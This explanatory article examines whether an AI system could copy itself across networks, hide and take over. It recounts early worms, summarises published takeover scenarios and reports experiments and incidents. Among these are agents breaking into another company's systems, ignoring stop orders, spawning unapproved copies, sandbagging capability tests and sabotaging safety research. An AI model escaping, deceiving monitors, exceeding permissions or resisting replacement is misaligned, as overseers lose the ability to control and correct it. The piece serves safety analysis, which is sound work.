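# Could an AI system spread across networked computers, hide, and take over?

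## What is the scenario, and what would have to be true for it to happen?

An AI takeover through computer networks has never happened. In this scenario, an AI system copies itself onto machines outside its developer's control. The people who run those machines either do not find out or cannot get rid of it. The system spreads to more machines and uses them to gain decisive power over people against their will.

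This scenario is one version of a wider worry, that people could lose control of AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The concern goes back to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, and experts still disagree about it. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. People could also lose control without any system spreading, by handing over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer oversee them, but the report treats that route separately.

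### The basic terms

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called its weights. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. The file is large, about 119 gigabytes for one of the models used in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Some companies keep their weights secret and let customers use the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer cannot take back.

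On its own, a model only turns input into output. To make it act, programmers surround it with a harness, software that carries out the model's output as actions on a computer and returns the results, step after step. The model and harness together are called an agent. To copy itself, an agent would have to move its weights, harness and instructions to the new machine. Researchers call it self-replication when an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help, and self-exfiltration when it copies its own weights out of its developer's control. Self-exfiltration can happen without self-replication, because the copied weights do nothing without compute, the processors and machines that train and run AI models. A capable model needs specialised chips with enough memory to hold its weights. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of internet-facing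 servers have such chips, so an AI system could break into many computers but be able to run itself on very few of them.

Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. Computers also keep logs, automatic records of which programs ran, who connected and what data moved. Investigators rely on logs after a break-in, so the scenario includes information control, meaning that the AI system would shape the records, alerts or reports people could use to learn what it was doing.

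*The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), by the computer scientist Eugene Spafford, defines a worm as a program that runs on its own and spreads complete, working copies of itself from one computer to the next. It defines a virus as code that attaches itself to another program and cannot run until someone runs that program. Earlier worms had a fixed set of ways to break into computers, but an AI agent might work out new ones as it spread.

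### Six claims

For the whole scenario to happen, six things would have to be true:

1. An AI system tries to spread, or a person releases one that does.
2. It gets out of the environment in which its operators put it.
3. It gets copies running on other machines.
4. The copies stay unnoticed, or people notice them and cannot remove them.
5. It grows, gaining machines faster than people take them away.
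6. The computers it holds give it power over people.

If any one of these conditions fails, the result is less than a takeover. A system that could spread but has no tendency to do so stays where it is. A system that gets out but finds no hardware to run on is just a stored file. Copies that run on a few dozen machines until an administrator deletes them are a security incident, and a large hidden network with no power over people is a much worse one. Researchers have names for some of these gradations. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that grades events by how badly they affect people and how hard the consequences are to interrupt. An event that scores low on both is a "deviation". Severe harm that people can still halt is "bounded" loss of control, and severe harm that is hard to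 stop is "strict" loss of control.

Uuk and colleagues summarise an argument by Dung (2025) that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. It has four premises: people can build AI systems capable of this; they will build them, because any actor that held back alone would be at too great a disadvantage; they will fail to align them, meaning to make them pursue the goals their makers intend; and misaligned systems will try to take power, since power is useful for almost any goal. These premises cover whether such systems will exist and what they will aim at, but not how they would take power, which the six claims above address. Someone could therefore accept all four premises and still doubt that AI would take over by copying itself across networks.

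The probability of the whole scenario is the chance of the first claim multiplied by the chance of each later claim, given that the ones before it have come true. Those later chances may be much higher than they would be for each claim alone, because nearly all six claims depend partly on how capable the system is. Skill at breaking into computers, for example, would help it escape a sandbox, spread to the next machine and then spread to a thousand more. Treating the claims as independent could therefore make the scenario seem much less likely than it is. If each had an even chance, that method would give one in 64, or less than 2 per cent.

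An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose future systems are equally likely to turn out very capable or rather weak. If they are capable, each claim independently has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and if they are weak, 10 per cent. Each claim then has a 50 per cent chance overall, but all six are true together about 27 per cent of the time.

Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. Spreading makes hiding harder, for example, because each additional machine is another place where somebody may notice something odd. Nobody has reliable numbers for any of this. Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence on eight properties that published threat models treat as necessary for loss of control, including autonomous replication, strategic deception and self-preservation. They declined to merge the grades into one estimate, noting that no one has shown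 the eight properties together would be sufficient and that no validated model specifies how they combine. Their evidence covers systems only up to mid-2025.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a system could do if it tried, and propensity is whether it tends to try. Neither term implies that the system has wishes or feelings. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities purely by a system's outputs and their effects.

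Much confusion about the evidence comes from mixing up capability and propensity. Air and colleagues measured capability by instructing models to break into deliberately weak test machines and copy a model across, which some models did. Their result doesn't show whether any model would do so unasked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a July 2026 incident in which models under test got onto the internet and into another company's systems. That incident bears on both capability and propensity, since OpenAI describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

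In practice, capability and propensity are hard to measure separately. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them a high score would lead to restrictions. A low score may therefore reflect a tendency to underperform rather than a lack of ability. There is also less research on propensity, which is one reason Uuk and colleagues focused on capability.

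Bengio and colleagues add a further condition, the environment in which people deploy a system. The risk depends on how critical the surrounding systems are (a power grid, say, or a cloud computing platform), what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with an administrator's password poses a different risk from one with no network connection, even if both run the same model. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low for loss of control. They also judged that such a scenario would require a system to use several of these capabilities together, over long periods and in real environments. The replication experiment and the OpenAI incident both came after that judgement.

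### Three settings

How hard the claims are to satisfy depends on where the copies run and who started them. Most people picture copies spreading over the internet to machines with many unconnected owners. In that case, the AI system has to keep finding suitable hardware, which is a serious obstacle. But no single organisation can see all the copies, and Air and colleagues write that "there is no single off switch" once replication is under way.

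An AI system could also spread without leaving its developer. AI companies run agents on their own computers, where the chips and weights are already in place, and those agents might start others that nobody had approved. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot assessment of the risk, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. Keeping one going is harder than starting it, because the company owns all the machines and can search them or switch them off.

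A person could also build a worm around an AI model and release it on purpose. The model's own inclinations would then hardly matter, because the person supplies the aim, and an open-weight model would not have to escape from a developer's environment. The copies would still have to find hardware and survive attempts to remove them. Whoever released the worm might also lose control of it, which is roughly what happened with the Morris worm, a much simpler program, in 1988.

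### Two early worms

The first programs called worms were written to make use of idle computers. *The "Worm" Programs* (1982), by Shoch and Hupp, describes their work at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where more than 100 computers shared a local network and many stood idle at night. Shoch and Hupp wanted to use them as one big machine. Their worms looked for idle computers, sent each one a request to restart and loaded a copy of the program onto it. When one machine dropped out, the rest of the worm found a replacement. The name came from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which a "tapeworm" runs loose in a network and nobody can kill it. The Xerox worms did not break into computers. A machine had to accept the request to restart, and the programs contained no code for writing to a user's disk.

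One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. In the morning they found that dozens of computers had crashed. Whenever someone restarted one, the worm soon took it over and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy had been corrupted while crossing the network, but they could not tell which machines still held active pieces, and some machines were behind locked doors. They had worried beforehand about something like this and had built in a message that ordered every running worm to halt. The message stopped the worm, but by then 100 machines around the building had crashed.

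Afterwards they added a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network, could shrink or shut down a worm that outgrew its limits, and kept a log so that they could work out later what had gone wrong. They had also learned that an ordinary fault could make a worm grow. If the network link failed between the two machines running a worm, each half would treat the other as dead and add a new machine, resulting in two worms.

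On the evening of 2 November 1988, someone released a worm on the internet, which no single person or organisation ran and which then connected some 60,000 computers, mostly for research. The worm broke into machines through flaws in common software and through weak passwords, copied itself and moved on. It took steps to hide, but it kept reinfecting machines it already occupied until some were too busy to do anything else, and this load gave it away. Staff at Stanford discovered it at about nine that evening, some four hours after its release. An hour later, two people at Berkeley noticed that a machine was unusually busy. The next morning, Spafford, at Purdue, found his machines so overloaded that he could not read his mail, which included a warning about the worm. He thought the problem was a hardware fault and asked for a restart.

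People stopped the worm by analyzing its code. Teams at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had captured copies by early Thursday, and by five in the morning the Berkeley group had worked out interim steps to halt the spread. Many sites disconnected from the network, and the Defense Communications Agency closed the mail links between the research network and the military one. Disconnecting protected those sites but also delayed the repairs, which were sent over the same network. Robert T. Morris, the worm's alleged author, had telephoned a Harvard acquaintance, who sent out an anonymous message in the small hours with brief instructions for stopping the worm. The message took well over 24 hours to get through because of the overload.

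The official account, *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), by the US Congress's auditors at the GAO, concluded that the worm was gone from most sites after two days and did no lasting damage. Nobody counted the infected machines. The usual figure of 6,000 reportedly comes from an estimate that the worm had reached 10 per cent of the computers at MIT, a percentage somebody then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked around put the number between 1,000 and 3,000. Computer experts told the GAO that a slightly enhanced version could have erased files, or could have gone undetected for weeks while it altered information on infected machines.

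## How do the best-known scenarios say it would unfold?

The worms of 1982 and 1988 did little except run and copy themselves. In the published scenarios of an AI takeover, the system has a larger aim, and copying itself is one of several ways to pursue it. In two of the six best-known scenarios, the system escapes from its developer and spreads to other computers. In the other four, people supply most of the machines because the system is useful to them. All six involve information control, but the people kept from knowing what is happening range from a few programmers to everyone on Earth.

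### A system that escapes and spreads

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic outline in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can help to improve itself. Second, it becomes better at AI design than its makers, and its abilities grow rapidly as each improvement speeds up the next. In the third phase, covert preparation, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative and hides how capable it has become. The fourth phase, in which it acts openly, begins when it is strong enough not to need secrecy. This phase may start with a strike that kills everyone who could resist.

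The system spreads during the covert phase, after its jump in intelligence. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it persuades someone to connect it or breaks out. Once on the internet, it can gain hardware and knowledge, and earn money to buy more of both. Bostrom does not think the outcome depends on this, however. He says a superintelligence's power lies in "its brain, not its hands", and expects that one human accomplice would probably be enough to complete the preparations.

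The argument therefore depends mainly on the step from intelligence to power. Bostrom names six "superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and earning money. A system has one of them only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation in that area, and strength in a few areas could let it acquire the others. Bostrom cites humans as a precedent, since they came to dominate the planet with brains only slightly more capable than those of other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that much larger increases in brain size came before humans appeared and brought no such power. He asked whether a superintelligence might stand to people as an elephant does to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no power to rule over them.

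Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, tell a more detailed story of the same type in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a fictional company called Galvanic finishes training a reasoning model called Sable, which turns out to have preferences that nobody intended. Sable escapes, expands and becomes superintelligent, and humanity dies out. Yudkowsky and Soares made Galvanic fairly careful so that readers could not blame the disaster on mere recklessness. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, they mention that the company has other AI systems supervising Sable and uses honeypots, which are traps that tempt a model to misbehave while testers watch.

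Sable's expansion is the part of the plot that most resembles a worm, and Yudkowsky and Soares could have left it out. They explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". If Galvanic had told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, the story could have skipped almost straight to a superintelligence. So showing that spreading over networks is difficult would count against this version of the story, in which Sable stays relatively unintelligent for as long as the plot allows, but it would not answer their main argument.

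Escape matters to Yudkowsky and Soares mostly because people cannot undo it. *Instrumental Convergence*, another of the book's online supplements, describes an AI that hides copies of itself where nobody would expect them, so that people would have to switch off the internet and every computer on the planet to get rid of it. But in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, they place the point of no return before the escape, when the company carries on despite warning signs. They accept that defences could improve, and *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* mentions a radical improvement in internet security that would make it harder for AIs to hide code.

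The book also gives Sable some features that present models lack, including a human-like long-term memory. A retelling by the media project AI in Context drops several of them. In the retelling, Sable runs as many separate copies rather than as one unified mind, and it reasons in text, as current language models do. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the project made the changes because more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a risky scenario, without any major breakthrough in design.

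### Copies that people make themselves

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, argued that a takeover does not require superhuman intelligence. His post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes, assumes AI systems about as capable as a skilled person working remotely, which win because there are so many of them.

Training an AI model takes far more computation than running it, so a company that has just trained one has enough computing power to run a great many copies. Karnofsky adapted estimates from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that training would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while one copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, of running time, which is enough to run about 300 million copies for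 a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and could research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

In Karnofsky's main version, nearly all this growth takes place in the open, and the systems only have to hide what some of the copies are doing. Companies run the copies because they are profitable, and the systems mostly behave themselves while they wait for an opportunity to act together. People could attack or switch off the places where most of the servers are, so to survive the systems need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can operate safely. Human allies might rent it for them, so that on paper it belonged to people. The systems might also set up "fakery" on a company's servers, appearing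 to work hard for the company while using its machines for their own ends.

Self-replication becomes important in a variant that Karnofsky puts in an appendix, where cautious people let human-level AI run on only a small part of the world's computers. He quotes Carl Shulman, who calls the unused machines "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies, and make money until the allies were running a huge number of copies. To outsiders, this might look like people renting servers for a trading business. Karnofsky considers this situation more dangerous in many ways, because the first AI to get loose would have few rivals for server space. Restricting how many copies run would therefore not remove the danger if an AI or its allies could still pay for or break into large amounts of suitable hardware.

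### Power from inside the company

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (2025) as a month-by-month forecast, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In January 2027, the company's safety team finds that its model Agent-2 might be able to break into AI servers, install copies of itself and evade detection if it got out and tried to. The model does not try, and the only copies that leave the company without permission are those China steals the next month.

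By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a successor, Agent-4, which has come to work against the company. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, Kokotajlo and colleagues write, because OpenBrain will give it more responsibility, including the design of the next model, as long as it appears to share the company's aims. Agent-4 intends to make that model, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

Researchers at the company then find signs that Agent-4 has been sabotaging safety research. Someone leaks their memo to the press, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using the model. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. In the scenario's "race" ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. The next model, Agent-5, has great influence over what the committee learns, so members never see evidence that would alarm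 them and quickly receive well-presented evidence that encourages them to trust it. The company still uses older models to watch Agent-5, but they are either too weak or on its side. Officials and military leaders come to rely on its advice. People build it a robot economy, and in 2030 its successor kills nearly everyone.

A summary of *AI 2027* also describes a "slowdown" ending in which people prevent this outcome. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and returns to a type of model whose written reasoning people can follow, so they can detect misalignment as it emerges. Humans stay in control, though a small committee holds most of the power. Which ending occurs depends on how the committee responds to an ambiguous warning.

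In August 2026, Cotra described a similar route, taking as her starting point the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. She had helped to investigate the incident for METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In her scenario, agents first establish a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. They recruit later, more capable models, try to make them loyal to the group, and weaken the company's security and monitoring. Meanwhile, the company hands over more and more of its work to these models, until the group in effect runs the company and the development of its future systems. If governments and armed forces depend on those systems by then, the group could seize power over them too.

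Cotra judged that the incident went "more than 50%" of the way to a complete takeover by AI. The figure describes how far the agents' behaviour had moved from the typical publicly known case of six months before, in which a single agent cheated on a test by altering it or finding the answers. It is not a probability. She considered how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-term their improper goals were, and how much they deceived. She thought another jump of that size could lead agents to try very hard to keep a rogue deployment going, and she expected them to be capable of establishing one within six months, or by about February 2027. She called the rest of the route to takeover plausible but gave no date for it.

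The "more than 50%" figure is Cotra's informed impression, and she gave no scale that others could use to check it. She also noted that the July agents had mainly tried to fool an automated scoring program and had made little effort to hide from human investigators. Her scenario requires AI systems to keep hiding from people, so the incident is weaker evidence for that step than for the agents' willingness to cooperate and break rules.

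### When nobody can check

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines an economy in which AI systems run factories, invest money, design weapons and build other AI systems. The scenario involves no escaped system and no single conspirator. The AI systems' work gets too complicated for people to evaluate directly, so people start to judge it by results, such as whether the products sell or the numbers in their bank accounts go up.

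In this scenario, AI systems fail in small ways at first. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a fraud, and an AI-run factory colludes with its auditors to report false revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications coming out of it so that everything looks fine. People respond sensibly by penalising systems whose good results later prove false, auditing the auditors, and installing more cameras and sensors. These measures work for a long time. But AI systems build and maintain more and more of the measuring equipment, and their training has taught them to make sure that nobody ever reports a problem.

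Eventually, people cannot tell a factory that makes weapons from one that makes household goods without asking another AI system. Some auditing systems always find nothing wrong, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always warn of a danger they cannot explain. In the end, machines take over or destroy the sensors and seize the data centres, and none of it shows up in any report. Anyone who tries to intervene is stopped or killed. By then, according to Christiano, people cannot build better sensors quickly enough, because they would have to anticipate new kinds of failure, and they do that far more slowly than the automated world changes. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he adds that people now have to understand a field quite well before they can put an AI system to work in it, but that AI may take over this task too.

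This story is almost entirely about controlling information. Spreading plays almost no part, since people have already put the systems everywhere. The systems also need less of a motive than those in the other scenarios, because each is only trying to make things look good by the measures people gave it. Christiano contrasts them with an AI that has some other goal and behaves well to gain power. That AI would only have to make sure that people could not take back the resources it controlled, and would not need to corrupt the sensors.

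### The scenarios side by side

| Scenario | Where the system runs | What it hides | From whom | Step that carries the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Its developer's machines, then others on the internet | Its abilities and aims | Its programmers, later everyone | Far greater intelligence brings decisive power |
| Christiano, 2021 | Factories, drones and data centres across the economy | Every sign of trouble | Everyone, including auditors and experts | People cannot improve their measurements fast enough |
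| Karnofsky, 2022 | Servers that people provide, then a protected headquarters | What some of the copies are doing | Companies and authorities | A huge population of copies acts together |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Its developer's machines, then places nobody would look | Where its copies are | Anyone who might shut it down | A superhuman system escapes and people cannot undo it |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | The company's data centres, later government and the military | Its aims and its sabotage of safety research | Company leaders and the oversight committee | It makes its successor loyal to itself while people keep it running |
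| Cotra, 2026 | The company's own machines | Agents that nobody approved | The company's staff | Later, more capable models join the hidden group |

The agreement between these authors would be stronger evidence if they had worked independently. Karnofsky summarises Bostrom's case before giving his own, takes his numbers from Cotra and refers readers to an earlier scenario by Christiano. Christiano says his story grew out of a community that had been refining such stories for years.

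### What the authors assume

Several writers state their largest assumptions openly. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reasons for later posts. Bostrom postpones the question of motive to the next chapter, and supposes that the system has no equal in the world. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, separates the claim that a superintelligence could bring everything on Earth under its control from two claims about its goals. The first is that intelligence does not determine a system's goals, and the second is that systems with very different goals will want many of the same things, such as resources. Someone could reject the claims about goals and still accept the one about ability.

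Christiano says that in his story alignment is harder, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse than he expects. He places the story at around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. In it, the world goes from starting to seem strange to changing beyond recognition in about three years, while his own guess ranged from 3 to 30 years. He thinks a much slower change would be significantly less frightening, because people would have time to solve the problems.

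Kokotajlo and colleagues say that for the part of their scenario set after late 2027, they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than themselves, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They also assume that by then AI systems will no longer reason mainly in words people can read. If the systems still reason in mostly honest English, they write, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic". Their forecast had 2027 as the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were later. In July 2025 they changed their median for fully automated coding to a date a year and a half later.

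The scenarios also state different assumptions about the number of rivals. In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, no other AI is as capable as Sable, while *AI 2027* has one dominant American company, OpenBrain. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revises this by giving OpenBrain two competitors only a month behind. An AI could also stay hidden for a long time. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that most writing on AI risk concentrates on sudden disasters and overlooks how much a system that does not age could gain by waiting.

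The scenarios also make other assumptions that they mostly don't discuss. In his outline, Bostrom treats the internet as a source of extra hardware but doesn't consider how many of its computers could run such a system. The question hardly arises in *AI 2027* or Cotra's scenario, where the company already owns the chips.

Both of those routes depend instead on AI systems being able to pass on their loyalties. OpenBrain failed to give Agent-4 the goals it intended, and Agent-4 has to succeed at the same task with Agent-5, a system more capable than itself. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult, and in their scenario Agent-4 has hundreds of thousands of superhuman researchers to work on it. Cotra's hidden agents would have far fewer resources, at least at the start, for winning over models more capable than themselves, and she does not explain how they would do it.

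People in the six scenarios never have an AI system that is loyal to them, as capable as the one they face and able to make itself understood. Bostrom assumes that the system they face has no equal, and Karnofsky assumes that most of the systems people turn to for help are part of the plot. Christiano's scenario has many AI inspectors. When readers asked why none of them would expose the final seizure of the sensors, he replied that people would have to be unable to recognise the plan as bad even with every catch pointed out to them. He called this one of the main ways in which the story was more pessimistic than his actual expectations.

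## Why would an AI system try to spread, and who else might release one?

Bostrom and Karnofsky both described how a takeover might go, but put off the question of why an AI system would attempt one. The usual answer is that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has plenty of resources, and copies on other machines could help with both. This motive requires no hatred of people or wish for freedom. A person could also start the spread on purpose, and the system would then need no motive of its own.

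### Why spreading would be useful

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted. In a conference talk on the paper, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot, which he said would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot can't play chess once it is off, so it would have a reason to resist being switched off. More resources would help it play, as they help with nearly everything, so it would also have a reason to break into other machines, copy itself and take whatever resources it can.

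Bostrom (2012) called this idea instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will*. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. Bostrom claimed that a few such goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, whatever that was, in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. His list includes surviving, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and gaining resources. He paired this idea with the claim that intelligence does not determine a system's goals.

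Most people want to stay alive for its own sake, but a program can make exact duplicates of itself, and Bostrom thought that preserving any particular copy might matter little to it as long as something with the same goals carried on. By that reasoning, an agent that had placed a copy elsewhere could let the original be deleted.

Bostrom also limited his claim, writing that gaining resources may not be worthwhile for agents that have no easy way to do it or that compete with others of similar power. An AI system would be in much the same position if it had to search for scarce hardware while security teams and other AI systems tried to track it down.

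### When would it be worth the risk?

Power could be useful to an AI system without being worth seeking. In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out what else would have to be true before a system sought it. The system would have to make plans and stick to them, and it would have to care about the results of its actions over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from extra computers, but it has no time to break into any.

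Carlsmith then compares the system's best "rogue" option with its best alternative. His comparison takes in the chance of success, the gain from success, anything the system would dislike doing on the way, the cost of failure, and how good the alternative is. A simplified version fits in one line. Going rogue pays if

pS + (1 − p)F > N

where p is the chance of success, S the value of success after subtracting whatever the system dislikes about the means, F the value of failure and N the value of the best alternative.

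The risk of discovery would restrain some AI systems much more than others, because some have less to lose by trying to spread. Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 100 to a system and failure 0. If carrying on with its work is worth 90, it should try to spread only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. That threshold falls to 10 per cent if carrying on is worth only 10, perhaps because its developer is about to replace it with a model that has other goals. This is why researchers test how models behave under threat of replacement.

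According to Carlsmith, the traditional argument looks so strong because the people who make it usually imagine a superintelligence that could take over easily and in many ways. Such a system would almost certainly succeed, so even a slight preference for having power would be enough to make it try. He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would be in this position if progress were very fast. But he also expects many slightly weaker AI systems to exist by then, some of them working on security and oversight.

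Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reached a similar conclusion more formally. He modelled an agent's choices as a branching tree, assigned it final goals at random, and asked whether it would tend to choose the branches that gave it more power. He found "at least an element of truth" in the claim that it would. In many situations, however, nobody can tell which option gives more power without knowing what the agent wants, so the theory predicts nothing. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. A system deciding whether to copy itself to a second server has no such chance, so the theory is least informative about the first step of the scenario.

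His proofs assume an agent that consistently maximises one measure of success. Omohundro had argued that advanced systems would become like this because inconsistent agents waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. Tarsney is sceptical of such arguments. Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, also used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not count power among them.

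### Would training prevent it?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power is useful and disputes what follows from that. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that he thinks others run together:

- Power would help many agents to reach their goals.
- Many agents will pursue power.
- Many agents will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

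Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but he finds that the argument's defenders have mostly supported the first.

This is a serious objection to the argument for takeover, but it has less force against the claim that an AI system might try to spread. A system could copy itself to a few machines without being willing to disempower anyone. A limited version of the second claim would be enough for that.

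Thorstad also argues that language models are unlikely to have such distorted goals. The standard examples of training gone wrong come from much simpler systems. One system that had learned to open chests with keys collected the keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Language models, he says, have learned from text on nearly every subject and understand morality and instructions far better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

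However, an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how an agent will act during a long task. The agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 ran on much more capable models than GPT-4o, and those models could presumably also have explained why breaking in was wrong. But Thorstad could fairly reply that nothing the agents did came close to his third claim.

Another objection is that current models may have no lasting goals. Air and colleagues concede that these models may lack any persistent motivation to replicate, but they expect this to change because companies are training models to work alone for longer, and an agent with a long task does better if nobody shuts it down. Carlsmith is less sure that business needs will push systems this far. He points out that many useful tasks are short, though some, such as helping a company grow over five years, are not.

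A goal can also persist in an agent's instructions, regardless of the model's character. In Air and colleagues' experiment with a chain of machines, each copy passed the original instructions to the next, so the goal lasted as long as the chain continued. People wrote those instructions, but an agent with a legitimate open-ended task could in principle write similar ones.

### A narrower motive

In reported cases, an AI agent typically takes a resource or permission that nobody gave it because something is blocking its task. This rarely looks like a plan to gain power. Training can encourage such behaviour because developers reward what they can measure. Thorstad cites a simulated agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head.

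*Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects incidents from public sources, including several from ordinary use. A coding agent setting up a demonstration account gave it a paid subscription without permission. Another agent, asked to fetch a verification code, ignored repeated orders to stop and signed up for an email service with its user's address. The collection's self-replication category includes a case in which an overloaded agent called JARVIS created a second agent, VISION, and put it into service without asking its user.

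Reports like these cannot show how common such behaviour is, since people post the surprising cases and seldom mention the sessions in which nothing happened. The JARVIS case also differs from the scenario because businesses routinely run extra copies of a program when demand rises, and the agent's fault was doing so without approval. A motive of this kind would normally end with the task, so it is more worrying when the task has no end, such as keeping a service running.

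### What experiments have found

Zhang, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested agents on tasks of this type in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025). They put the agents in charge of a service on a cluster of computers like those that companies use. They tested 21 models, counting some twice because they were run both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each had ten trials at each of two tasks, neither of which mentioned copying. In the first, requests piled up and the agent had to restore a normal response time. In the second, an automatic process kept shutting down instances of the service, and the agent had to keep the service available.

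Zhang and colleagues counted how often an agent made more copies than the task required, and reported that over half of the models showed a pronounced tendency to do so. The results for individual models varied a great deal from one task to the other:

| Model | Trials with too many copies: overloaded service | Trials with too many copies: shrinking service |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
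| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% |

If each model had a stable tendency to spread, the two columns should look more alike. In the second task, the researchers counted an agent as successful if it set up a new, separate instance that the shutdowns did not reach. An agent that did this was following its instructions. The closed models in the test ran on their developers' computers, so the "copies" they made contained no weights.

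In a follow-up with four models, Zhang and colleagues repeated the first task but forbade the agents to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, and o4-mini made them in two trials out of ten, down from nine. Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in all ten trials, and Qwen3-32B did so in nine. The researchers then added a warning that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. With the warning, o4-mini made copies in three trials instead of two, and the other three models made them as often as before. The researchers describe o4-mini's increase as a concerning tendency to disregard constraints "when self-preservation is at stake", but the difference is a single trial.

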